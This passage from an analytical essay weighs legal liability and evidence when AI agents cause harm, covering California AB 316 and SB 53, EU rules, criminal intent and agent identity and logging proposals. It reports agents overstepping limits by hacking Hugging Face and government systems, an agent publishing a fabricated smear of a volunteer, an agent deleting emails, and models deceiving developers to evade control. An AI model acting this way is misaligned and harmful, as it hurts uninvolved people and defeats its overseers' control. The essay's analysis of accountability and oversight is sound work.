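Supporters of the bill often cited a Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, without needing to ask whether anyone at Air Canada had told the chatbot to make the offer.

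The defence that AB 316 removes was probably weak already. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports that there are no examples of a defendant using it successfully. The law may still save plaintiffs time by preventing companies from raising it.

A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that in a negligence claim, this means showing that the defendant had a duty to take care, didn't take it, and thereby caused the injury. One of the bill's supporters, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), acknowledged that the bill doesn't make cases any easier for plaintiffs to prove.

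A late change may have weakened the law further. Quoting an earlier analysis, the Assembly committee wrote in May 2025 that defendants might argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, an argument the bill sought to rule out. The technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude relevant evidence. Lawmakers amended it in September, and the final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

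An operator in California can't argue that "the agent did it by itself", but can still argue that nobody could have expected an agent that fixes scientific software to attack a volunteer. Both arguments would often use the same facts. The second argument should get harder to make as widely reported incidents give later operators more warning.

### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law had to deal with unsupervised software much earlier. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing what it does. Every US state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

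Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Massachusetts's *Section 14* uses the same words. According to the official comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. If an operator lets an agent buy supplies, and the agent runs on a timer at night and orders 100 boxes of paper, the operator can't escape the contract just because they were asleep.

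The drafters assumed that the programs of 1999 could act only within their preset programming, but thought it conceivable that later ones would "act autonomously, and not just automatically." If that happened, courts could interpret the definition to take account of it. Today's agents choose actions that nobody programmed, so a court may have to decide how far the old rule extends.

The seller in this example would still have to prove several things:

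- The order came from this operator's agent. Section 9 allows any kind of proof, including evidence from a security procedure such as a password or cryptographic key. The operator can answer with evidence of forgery, for instance that a stranger had stolen the key.
- Both sides had agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer this from the circumstances, so it needn't be a formal agreement.
- The exchange meets the ordinary rules for a contract, which the model law leaves in place.

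In Moltbook's first days, the exposed keys would have made it hard to prove who had sent something. The model law also covers only dealings between people in business, commerce or government, so it would help decide who pays for the paper but wouldn't help someone an agent had insulted on a blog.

### Europe: liability without fault

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so it doesn't cover the agents behind the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

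The preamble to the *Directive on liability for defective products* addresses software that learns. A manufacturer who designs a product that can develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Under another rule, the manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink when a defect and another person's action together cause the damage. A company whose defective agent acted on a stranger's malicious message would still owe the victim full compensation.

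The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Outsiders rarely have the records to prove this, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

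The directive leaves out much of the harm that agents have caused. Only natural persons can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not. The harm must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the loss of data not used for work. Someone whose agent deleted private family photos might have a claim, unless they could restore the photos for free. The directive does not cover damage to reputation, although other laws may.

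The directive also deals mainly with manufacturers, whereas Shambaugh wants to make operators liable. A hobbyist who writes a combative personality file and runs the agent at home probably doesn't count as a manufacturer. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect many volunteer developers of agent programs.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible, including for harm during testing. As of late October 2026, lawmakers were split over whether to bring the rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament who argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative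 if it explodes in someone's house.

### If nobody can find the operator

An obvious objection to operator liability is that a victim can't sue someone they can't identify. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, stayed anonymous even after coming forward.

This affects the earlier example, which assumed that operator duties work. Suppose that the rules themselves cost 2 and the rest of the loss is harm that they fail to prevent. Let *t* be the share of harm that comes from operators whom the authorities can find, and suppose that the rules prevent no harm from anyone else. The loss from operator duties is then:

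- 12 − 9*t* if a person directed the action
- 12 − 8*t* if the agent acted autonomously

If the authorities can find everyone, *t* is 100% and the losses are 3 and 4, as before. If they can find nobody, the loss is 12 under both explanations, which is worse than waiting. Operator duties lead to a smaller loss than waiting under both explanations only if *t* is above 25%.

*t* may also depend on whether a person directed the agent. Someone who plans to harass people will probably hide more carefully than a hobbyist who leaves an agent running. If the rules reached the operators behind 10% of directed harm and 60% of autonomous harm, the losses would be 11.1 and 7.2 respectively. Waiting would then be better for directed harm, and operator duties would be better for autonomous harm, so one option would no longer be best in both cases. This is a serious problem for a rule that relies on liability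 alone.

Shambaugh answers that liability should come with traceability and duties for platforms. Even careful operators leave some traces. MJ Rathbun's operator reports spreading the agent's work among several model companies, but a company that charges for its model may still know who paid. Payment records don't help if the operator runs a free model at home. However, an agent that posts in public still needs an account on a website, and the site's owner can set conditions for having one.

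The EU's product liability directive already has a way to deal with missing defendants. If an injured person can't identify a liable company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable. Some online marketplaces fall under the same rule. The directive also lets countries set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who can't recover from anyone.

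A similar rule for agents could make a website pay for the harm an agent causes unless the website identifies the agent's operator within a month. Websites would then have a strong reason to find out who runs the agents they host. They might also demand identity documents from everyone, since they often can't tell agents from people.

### The burden on harmless users

Most people who run agents don't harm anyone, and a general rule would apply to them too. 10a Labs classed about 82% of Moltbook posts as benign. The share of harmless operators may be higher, because a few accounts can produce thousands of bad posts and 10a Labs acknowledges that its "manipulative" category probably included some harmless posts.

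Opponents of AB 316 made a version of this objection. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would cause a flood of lawsuits and discourage investment. It also called the bill premature because it restricted what defendants could argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet feared that companies would become liable for any harm connected with AI, even if they had been careful.

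The Assembly committee replied that the bill doesn't change the grounds for liability. Someone who takes reasonable care, or whose agent only posts jokes, owes nothing under it. One of the bill's sponsors added that waiting has drawbacks too, saying that courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to ordinary product liability law.

These are good replies, but they don't remove the burden entirely. According to the Senate's analysis, removing a defence may encourage people to file suits they otherwise wouldn't, and even a defendant who wins usually has to pay a lawyer. The replies also work only for liability based on fault. A duty to register every agent would take up harmless operators' time, and perhaps reduce their privacy, before anything had gone wrong.

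Whether requiring registration is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious the harm is. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 causes $50,000 of harm each year and that registration would prevent half of it. The benefit is then $2.50 per agent per year. On those made-up figures, a short online form might be worth requiring, but a yearly inspection would not be.

Lawmakers can also reduce the burden with exemptions, as the EU did for non-commercial free software. This protects volunteers who couldn't afford damages. But people injured by such software can't claim from its developers under the directive, whether or not a person told the software to take the harmful action.

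## When does the answer change what should be done?

The best duties to impose on operators may be the same whether or not a person directed a given attack. But a prosecutor deciding whether to charge a particular operator, or an engineer deciding whether to change a particular model, may need to know if a person asked for the harmful act.

### Blame

Criminal law usually grades offenders by their state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk a careful person would have noticed.

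MJ Rathbun's operator could have been in any of these positions:

| What the operator did | Degree of fault |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to attack Shambaugh, or approved the attack | Purpose |
| Knew the agent might attack people and left it running anyway | Recklessness |
| Never considered this, although a careful person would have | Negligence |
| Ran an agent that nobody could have expected to attack anyone | None |

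Only the top row describes a human-directed attack, so proof that nobody asked for the article would rule out the worst explanation. The operator could still be anything from reckless to blameless.

In US defamation law, what the publisher knew about the truth of the statements also matters. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues has had to show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. A private person can usually win by showing negligence, but must show knowledge or recklessness to get punitive damages if the statement involves a matter of public concern.

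If the agent published its article before anyone had read it, nobody knew that it contained invented details, and Shambaugh would have to argue that letting an agent publish unchecked was itself careless or reckless. An order from the operator would help his case, but an operator who typed "call him out on the blog" might still not have known that the model would make things up. The operator also says they heard about the bad reaction to the article, which stayed online. A court might hold them responsible for leaving it up even if they had no part in writing it.

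Hacking law depends even more on intent. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that this kind of law assumes a human intended the break-in. If a criminal had sent agents to attack Hugging Face, the statute would apply easily. Since the agents chose the target, a prosecutor would have to find someone at OpenAI who intended the access. Parts of the statute cover reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally gained access.

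*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that nobody had faced criminal charges over the intrusion by mid-October 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to "AI agent operators". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a wider debate over whether to use the CFAA, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or a new law. Congress could make the distinction between autonomous and human-directed agents matter less by punishing careless operators, but the law would then treat a mistake more like a deliberate break-in.

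A civil case raises the same difficulty. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. That law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to do so. The complaint also cites the new section of the Civil Code that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

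That section removes an excuse, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. The nonprofit therefore argues, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI's own timeline gives this some support, since staff saw agents misusing internal systems before the attack. But staff could have known that agents were misbehaving without knowing that they would break into another company. An order from an employee would have made OpenAI's knowledge much easier to prove. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

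### Repair

When a person orders an attack, the obvious response is to stop that person, for example by closing their accounts or prosecuting them. If nobody ordered it, punishing the operator leaves the cause in place, and the same thing could happen again when someone else runs the same model with similar settings.

Summer Yue's inbox is a simple example. If she had told her agent to delete the emails, the software would not have needed fixing. But if the software lost her instruction, as she says, other OpenClaw users could have the same problem, and the natural remedy is to make the software keep such instructions.

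If nobody directed MJ Rathbun's attack, that would be a reason to examine the personality prompts that OpenClaw's users share and to find out which models become aggressive when given them. In the Hugging Face case, the lack of human direction means repairing the impossible test tasks and finding out why so many agents joined an attack they recognised as out of bounds. Arresting a hacker would not have repaired the tasks or explained why the agents joined.

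The two kinds of repair can overlap. If an operator orders a smear and the model readily writes it, the developer may want to train the model to refuse. But that training also makes it less useful to people with good reasons for similar requests, such as a journalist investigating a public figure. Training a model not to attack strangers when nobody has asked it to should reduce its usefulness less, since almost nobody wants that behaviour.

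### Estimating the risk

Incidents also help people judge how dangerous a model is. Suppose a million agents run for a year and 20 of them publish attacks on strangers. If nobody requested the attacks, the rate of unprompted attacks is 20 per million agents a year. If operators ordered 16 of them, the rate is 4. In that case, someone who counts all 20 as unprompted overestimates the rate fivefold, and someone who dismisses them all as hoaxes puts it at zero.

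As with Moltbook's viral screenshots, staged incidents are probably over-represented in the news, so news reports are a poor basis for such estimates.

A harmful act that someone ordered is still evidence of what a model can do. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists a model's capabilities separately from its propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways). If a person orders an agent to break into a company and it succeeds, the model has the capability, and its safeguards failed to stop it. Breaking in without an order would also be evidence of a propensity.

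The difference affects how to design a test. Under the code, a company that tests for misuse should be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. A tester who wants to know what a model does without being asked has to leave out the harmful request, or the result will mostly show that the model follows instructions.

Even an undirected attack is, by itself, little evidence of how often such attacks happen in general. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one unusual evaluation with reduced safeguards can't provide a base rate. That warning is fair for ordinary agents. The evidence is stronger for tests like OpenAI's, because hundreds of agents joined the attack, but they were in contact with each other, so they don't count as hundreds of independent trials.

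### Two more options in the loss example

With only operator duties and waiting to choose from, knowing who directed an action was worth nothing. This changes if we add two measures that each suit one explanation. These losses are made up too:

| Option | Loss if directed | Loss if autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Operator duties | 3 | 4 |
| Waiting | 10 | 10 |
| Prosecuting the operator | 1 | 8 |
| Withdrawing the model | 7 | 1 |

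Prosecution works well against someone who ordered an attack, but does little about a model that attacks unasked. Withdrawing the model stops its unprompted attacks, but someone who wants to harass people can switch to another model, and harmless users lose a tool.

If the two explanations are equally likely, the expected losses are 3.5 for operator duties, 4.5 for prosecution, 4 for withdrawal and 10 for waiting. Operator duties are still the best single choice. But someone who knew the answer would prosecute in one case and withdraw the model in the other, for a loss of 1 either way. Knowing the answer would therefore reduce the expected loss by 2.5, from 3.5 to 1.

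The best choice now also depends on *p*, the probability that a person directed the action:

- Operator duties: 4 − *p*
- Prosecution: 8 − 7*p*
- Withdrawal: 1 + 6*p*

Withdrawal is best when *p* is below about 43%, prosecution when it is above about 67%, and operator duties in between. With Shambaugh's odds, *p* is 25%, so withdrawal is best, with an expected loss of 2.5. Someone who is 90% sure that a person gave the order should prefer prosecution, which has an expected loss of 1.7. Earlier, these two people could agree on operator duties while disagreeing about the facts, but now they have to settle the facts before they can agree on what to do.

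This isn't a reason to postpone the duties. Suppose that the losses build up evenly over ten months, that an investigation takes two months, and that changing course costs nothing:

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Impose duties and never investigate | 3.5 |
| Do nothing for two months, then use the measure that fits | 2.8 |
| Impose duties for two months, then use the measure that fits | 1.5 |

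Acting at once and also investigating is better than doing either alone. This combination is better than permanent duties by 2, so the investigation is worth doing if the combined burden of investigating and changing course is less than 2. In practice, a legislature could also keep the duties while a prosecutor or a developer deals with the particular case.

An unreliable investigation is worth much less. If its verdict is right 80% of the time under either explanation, the expected loss after acting on it is 2.3, so the verdict is worth 1.2 before counting any delay. If it is right only 60% of the time, the loss is 3.4 and the verdict is worth 0.1. Evidence such as the timing of posts may be no more reliable than 60%.

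### Rules that draw a line

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. Under State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

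| What the model does | Is a person's role part of the definition? |
|---|---|
| Gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | No, and a person would normally have asked for the help |
| Carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Yes, there must be "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
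| Evades the control of its developer or user | Yes, the people in charge must have lost control |

The condition that there is no meaningful oversight is close to the distinction between autonomous and human-directed acts, but not the same. If a criminal tells agents to rob a bank and then goes to bed, the robbery is human-directed but may happen without meaningful oversight. A criminal who approves every command could cause the same damage without meeting the condition.

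The law requires companies to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But they don't have to report it if the deception happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exemption is sensible, since otherwise the companies that test hardest for deception would have the most incidents to report.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they must explain on the form why the incident qualifies, which an outsider would often struggle to do.

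SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack was autonomous, but most of the law's categories require death, injury or damage on a huge scale. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, now calls the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

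The EU code is voluntary. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's drafting chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations the chapter covers. Under the chapter, companies assess four risks separately: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The entries for weapons and cyber offence are mainly about models that make attacks easier for "malicious actors".

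The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about both loss of control and cyber offence, since the agents used hacking skills against a target that nobody had given them. If a criminal had ordered the same attack, it would be evidence mainly about cyber offence. A company that misjudged whether anyone ordered the attack could therefore revise the wrong risk estimate.

The code's reporting deadlines also fit with acting before the answer is known. When a company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to send an initial report covering the dates, the harm, the chain of events and its response. The root-cause analysis, which includes "the inputs used", can wait for the final report, which is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Those inputs might show whether a person asked for the attack. A recital states that reporting an incident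 is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company needn't settle who was at fault before it reports.

### A data breach in Spain

On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced the first notification it had received of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then autonomously looked for flaws in the application and found one that let it change personal data and open invoices. The agency adds that a third party reportedly used the agent to link the stages of the attack.

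"Autonomous" here describes how the agent worked once it was inside. Parker (2026), in *AI That Acts Alone Doesn't Decide Alone*, compares the agent to a driver whose passenger asks to go to Madrid. The driver chooses the route and gets around roadblocks, but the passenger chose the destination. Applied to the breach, this gives:

| Decision | Who probably made it |
|---|---|
| Attack somebody | The third party |
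| Attack this organisation | The third party, unless the agent could choose its own targets |
| Look for flaws in the application | The agent |
| Change personal data and open invoices | Unknown, since the third party may have asked for this or left it to the agent |

The attack is therefore best classed as human-directed, with an agent choosing at least some of the means. The headline *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) is accurate about the means, but a reader could easily conclude from it that nobody ordered the attack.

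The classification is still provisional. The agency's information comes from the organisation that suffered the breach, and the agency has not yet analysed it. Like Hugging Face in July, that organisation presumably saw the agent's actions but not its instructions, so it could be wrong about who was behind the actions. An agent given a harmless research task could in principle have broken in without being told to. That seems less likely here, because such an agent would have little reason to change personal data.

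Much of the response is the same whether or not a person directed the agent. The organisation has to close the flaw and work out whose data the agent changed. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency also wants organisations to plan explicitly for attacks that use AI, and to check whether response procedures built for manual attacks are too slow. But the police should look for a culprit only if someone gave the order, and the model's developer, whom the agency didn't name, has more to investigate if nobody did.

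### Who is responsible for a "rogue" agent?

The journalist Eoin Higgins thinks that the language of autonomy mostly helps AI companies. *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) responds to news that OpenAI's agents had got into Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their assigned tasks. Higgins argues that "rogue" implies an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and he sees no sign that OpenAI had prohibited hacking. OpenAI could have told its agents not to enter private servers. In his view, blaming the agents lets the company avoid its responsibility.

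Higgins has a point about the word "rogue", which makes the agents sound more defiant than they were if nobody told them to stay out of private servers. Companies have also tried to excuse themselves by blaming their AI systems, as Air Canada in effect did with its chatbot.

But he goes further and claims that AI can't take independent actions at all, and his own evidence counts against this. He quotes a New York Times report that people had directed the systems to do fairly mundane data collection, and that the systems resorted to hacking when they had trouble getting the data. This suggests that the agents chose to hack. Failing to forbid something is different from requesting it. If a firm sends an employee to collect a document and he breaks a window to get it, the firm hasn't ordered a burglary, even if it had no rule against breaking in.

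Higgins suspects that OpenAI gave no such instruction because it wanted to see whether the agents would hack. If that were true, the company would be much more to blame, but a missing instruction is weak evidence for it, because people often forget to forbid things they don't expect. His argument also fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly, because those agents had explicit limits and recognised that the attack went beyond them.

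An agent's independence needn't excuse the company behind it. Higgins, whose main worry is responsibility, assumes that it would, which helps the companies. A carmaker can owe compensation when its brakes fail, even though nobody at the company ordered a crash. OpenAI chose the tests, tools and safeguards, and it resumed testing after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. People can criticise each of those decisions while accepting that no employee chose Hugging Face as a target. Dubach takes a similar view, noting that the models took many steps without approval but that people selected the goal, tools and permissions.

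Denying that the agents acted independently would also make the problem harder to fix. The EU code lists "lawlessness" as a propensity, meaning acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. A model can have this propensity even if nobody has forbidden anything. An agent that turns to hacking when it can't get data from a website is an example, and its developer needs to know that the idea came from the model.

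### The cost of each mistake

When people mistake a staged act for an autonomous one, the person who staged it can blame the machine. The mistake also causes false alarms, like the headlines about Moltbook's plots against humanity, and people who later learn that the plots were jokes may ignore a real warning. In the loss example, the mistake leads to withdrawing a model when prosecution was the right response, which results in a loss of 7 instead of 1.

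The opposite mistake, blaming a person for what a model did, hides the model's fault. For two months, nobody told the Philadelphia police that their false tip had come from Claude. If OpenAI had not recognised its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, police might have kept looking for a hacker who didn't exist. In the example, this mistake leads to prosecution when the model was at fault, and the loss is 8 instead of 1.

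Those made-up losses are nearly equal, but a hidden fault does more harm as more people use the model. If a fault causes one attack a week for every 10,000 agents, and 50,000 agents run the model, there will be about five attacks a week until someone fixes it. A person who escapes blame can also keep doing harm, especially with a hundred agents, but stopping that person ends the harm. So for a widely used model, overlooking a real fault is usually worse than investigating a hoax.

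The two responses also need different amounts of proof. A criminal court convicts only when there is no reasonable doubt, because a mistake could send an innocent person to prison. Testing a model again costs little and harms nobody if the suspicion proves wrong. Shambaugh put the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, which is far too low to convict anyone. His 75% for an undirected attack is easily high enough to justify testing a model with the published personality file on some staged rejections.

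## What would let outsiders tell the difference?

A prosecutor trying to prove that somebody ordered an attack mostly depends on records the operator happened to keep. Several groups have proposed ways to create better records in advance. Most would make it easier to identify whose agent acted, but few would show who wrote the words, what triggered the action or who chose the goal.

### What agents disclose now

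*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Seven had published, stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The researchers read documentation and did not test the agents, so some may disclose more than their makers have written down.

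*When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), a contributed article in VentureBeat, reports a more recent figure from Arkose Labs, which sells software for detecting agents. In 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate, the website received no verified information about the agent's identity or who it was acting for. Arkose profits from the problem it measures, and it decided for itself which sessions were legitimate. The figure also covers only identity, so even the other 2.3% of sessions may not have revealed whether a person had asked for what the agent did.

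Companies often have the same trouble with agents on their own systems. Stojan cites a Cloud Security Alliance note in which 68% of organisations could not reliably distinguish agent from human activity in their logs. The note draws on vendor-sponsored surveys, so this figure also needs some caution.

### Identifiers and registered operators

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI has worked on several of the main proposals. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each aeroplane has a registration number.

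*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that an identifier could connect helper agents to the agent that created them, which would help when one agent splits a harmful task among many others. But an agent that is breaking into a company has little reason to show its identifier, and someone could steal another agent's.

Registration would connect an agent to a person or company. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to a car's number plate. The name needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a legal case.

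With such a system, Scott Shambaugh might have learned who ran MJ Rathbun. He would still have had only the operator's word that nobody ordered the attack, because identifying an agent's operator doesn't show who decided what the agent did. But a denial from a named person would be somewhat better evidence than an anonymous one, and investigators would know whose computer to examine.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a more ambitious principle of "traceable identity", which would let people trace each action to a particular agent and find out whom the agent was acting for and what it was authorised to do. An agent's authorisation is better evidence of human direction than its identity is, but someone who permits an agent to post on a website hasn't necessarily asked for a particular post.

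Standards for this are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked the public basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last longer than one task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. On 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

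NIST's questions are about agents inside companies, so the answers may not help much with a hobbyist's agent on a public website. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity. In April, *AI Identity* (2026) found no federal law on AI identity and no technical standard that covers every stage of delegating authority to agents.

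### Signed requests

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a more detailed proposal from web engineers, describes how an agent could sign its requests to websites. It is an unfinished draft, dated 1 September, from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

The method uses two linked keys. The agent's provider keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the web address, so that the site can find the public key and use it to check the signature. Anyone can do this check, but only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes.

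Signatures would have reduced the damage when Moltbook exposed its agents' secret keys, because the site would have needed to store only public keys, which can't be used to impersonate an agent.

However, the signature doesn't have to cover the text of a post. If it covers little more than the website's name, someone who intercepts it can attach it to a different message to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. To protect the text, the agent must also sign a digest, a short code computed from the text.

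Even then, a signature proves only that someone with the agent's key signed the request. Whether the agent decides to write a manifesto after a timer wakes it or the operator types "write a manifesto", the same software signs the post with the same key, and the website receives a valid signature. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", and they leave how a user directs an agent outside the scope of the draft.

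Another draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent's provider publish a card with its identity, purpose and keys. The stated purpose would indicate the agent's goal only in general terms. A card for MJ Rathbun could have read "fixes bugs in scientific software", which would have been true but given no hint of the attack.

### Making and checking a log entry

Logs could reveal more because they can include what happened before the agent acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording an agent's actions, intermediate outputs and relevant context so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, wants the record to include where the agent's information came from and when the agent read it. Without those details, Goli argues, investigators can reconstruct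 what an agent did but can't reliably establish what influenced it.

Here is what an entry might contain if an agent posts to Moltbook after its timer goes off at 3 a.m.:

| Field | Content of entry 42 |
|---|---|
| Time | 03:00:07 |
| What started the run | Heartbeat timer |
| What the model read | Hash of the full input |
| What the agent did | Posted to Moltbook, with a hash of the text |
| Link to the previous entry | Hash of entry 41 |

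A hash is a code of fixed length that software computes from a text. With a secure method, changing one comma produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. The software would then do the following:

1. Compute a hash of the whole of entry 42.
2. Sign that hash with the agent's private key.
3. Send the signed hash at once to an independent service, which stores it with the time of arrival.
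4. Include the hash of entry 42 in entry 43, so that the entries form a chain.

Months later, an investigator could ask the operator for the entry, the full input and the text of the post. The check has four parts:

1. Compute the hashes of the input and the post again, and compare them with those in the entry.
2. Compute the hash of the entry again, and compare it with the independent service's copy.
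3. Check the signature with the public key.
4. Check that entry 42 contains the hash of entry 41, and that entry 43 contains the hash of entry 42.

If the operator had later changed "operator's message" to "heartbeat timer", the second comparison would fail, and if they had deleted an entry, the chain would have a gap. Without the independent copy, an operator who holds the private key could rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

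These checks can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it. An operator who controls the computer could alter the program to record "heartbeat timer" whenever they type an order, and the entry would pass every check.

The operator could add "write an article attacking Shambaugh" to the agent's checklist and wait for the timer, without falsifying anything. The log entry would correctly list the timer as the trigger, and only someone who read the full input would find the order.

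A log kept by the company that runs the model would be harder to fake. Any order the model received must appear in the text sent to that company, and the operator can't edit the company's copy. But the company might not be able to tell whether a person or the agent wrote a particular line in a file, and it would have no record if the operator ran a model on their own hardware.

Chan and colleagues suggest recording human involvement more directly, through an "oversight layer" that would let a person review an agent's actions and reject them. The layer could also record when a user explicitly approved an action that harmed someone. A recorded approval would be strong evidence that a person directed the action, but a missing one would be much weaker evidence that nobody did, since the operator could have given the order some other way.

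### Access for investigators

A log is useful only if somebody independent can read it. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The three US agencies advise these organisations to keep evidence, notify the government and work with independent auditors.

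The agencies also count an event as a "control incident" only if the agent took significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning that it was "not directed to take the action by its operator or any adversarial source." A company that follows this definition therefore has to find out whether anyone directed the agent before it can classify what happened.

The practices are voluntary, so they don't guarantee anyone access. METR negotiated different terms with OpenAI and Anthropic. A legal guarantee could settle in advance which records investigators may read, what they may publish and how long companies must keep the records. In one case Goli describes, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but the agency responsible did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. By then, a company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no logs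 of the incident for investigators to read.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who wrote the words? | What triggered the action? | Who chose the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | No | No | No |
| Operator registration | No | No, but it gives investigators someone to question | No |
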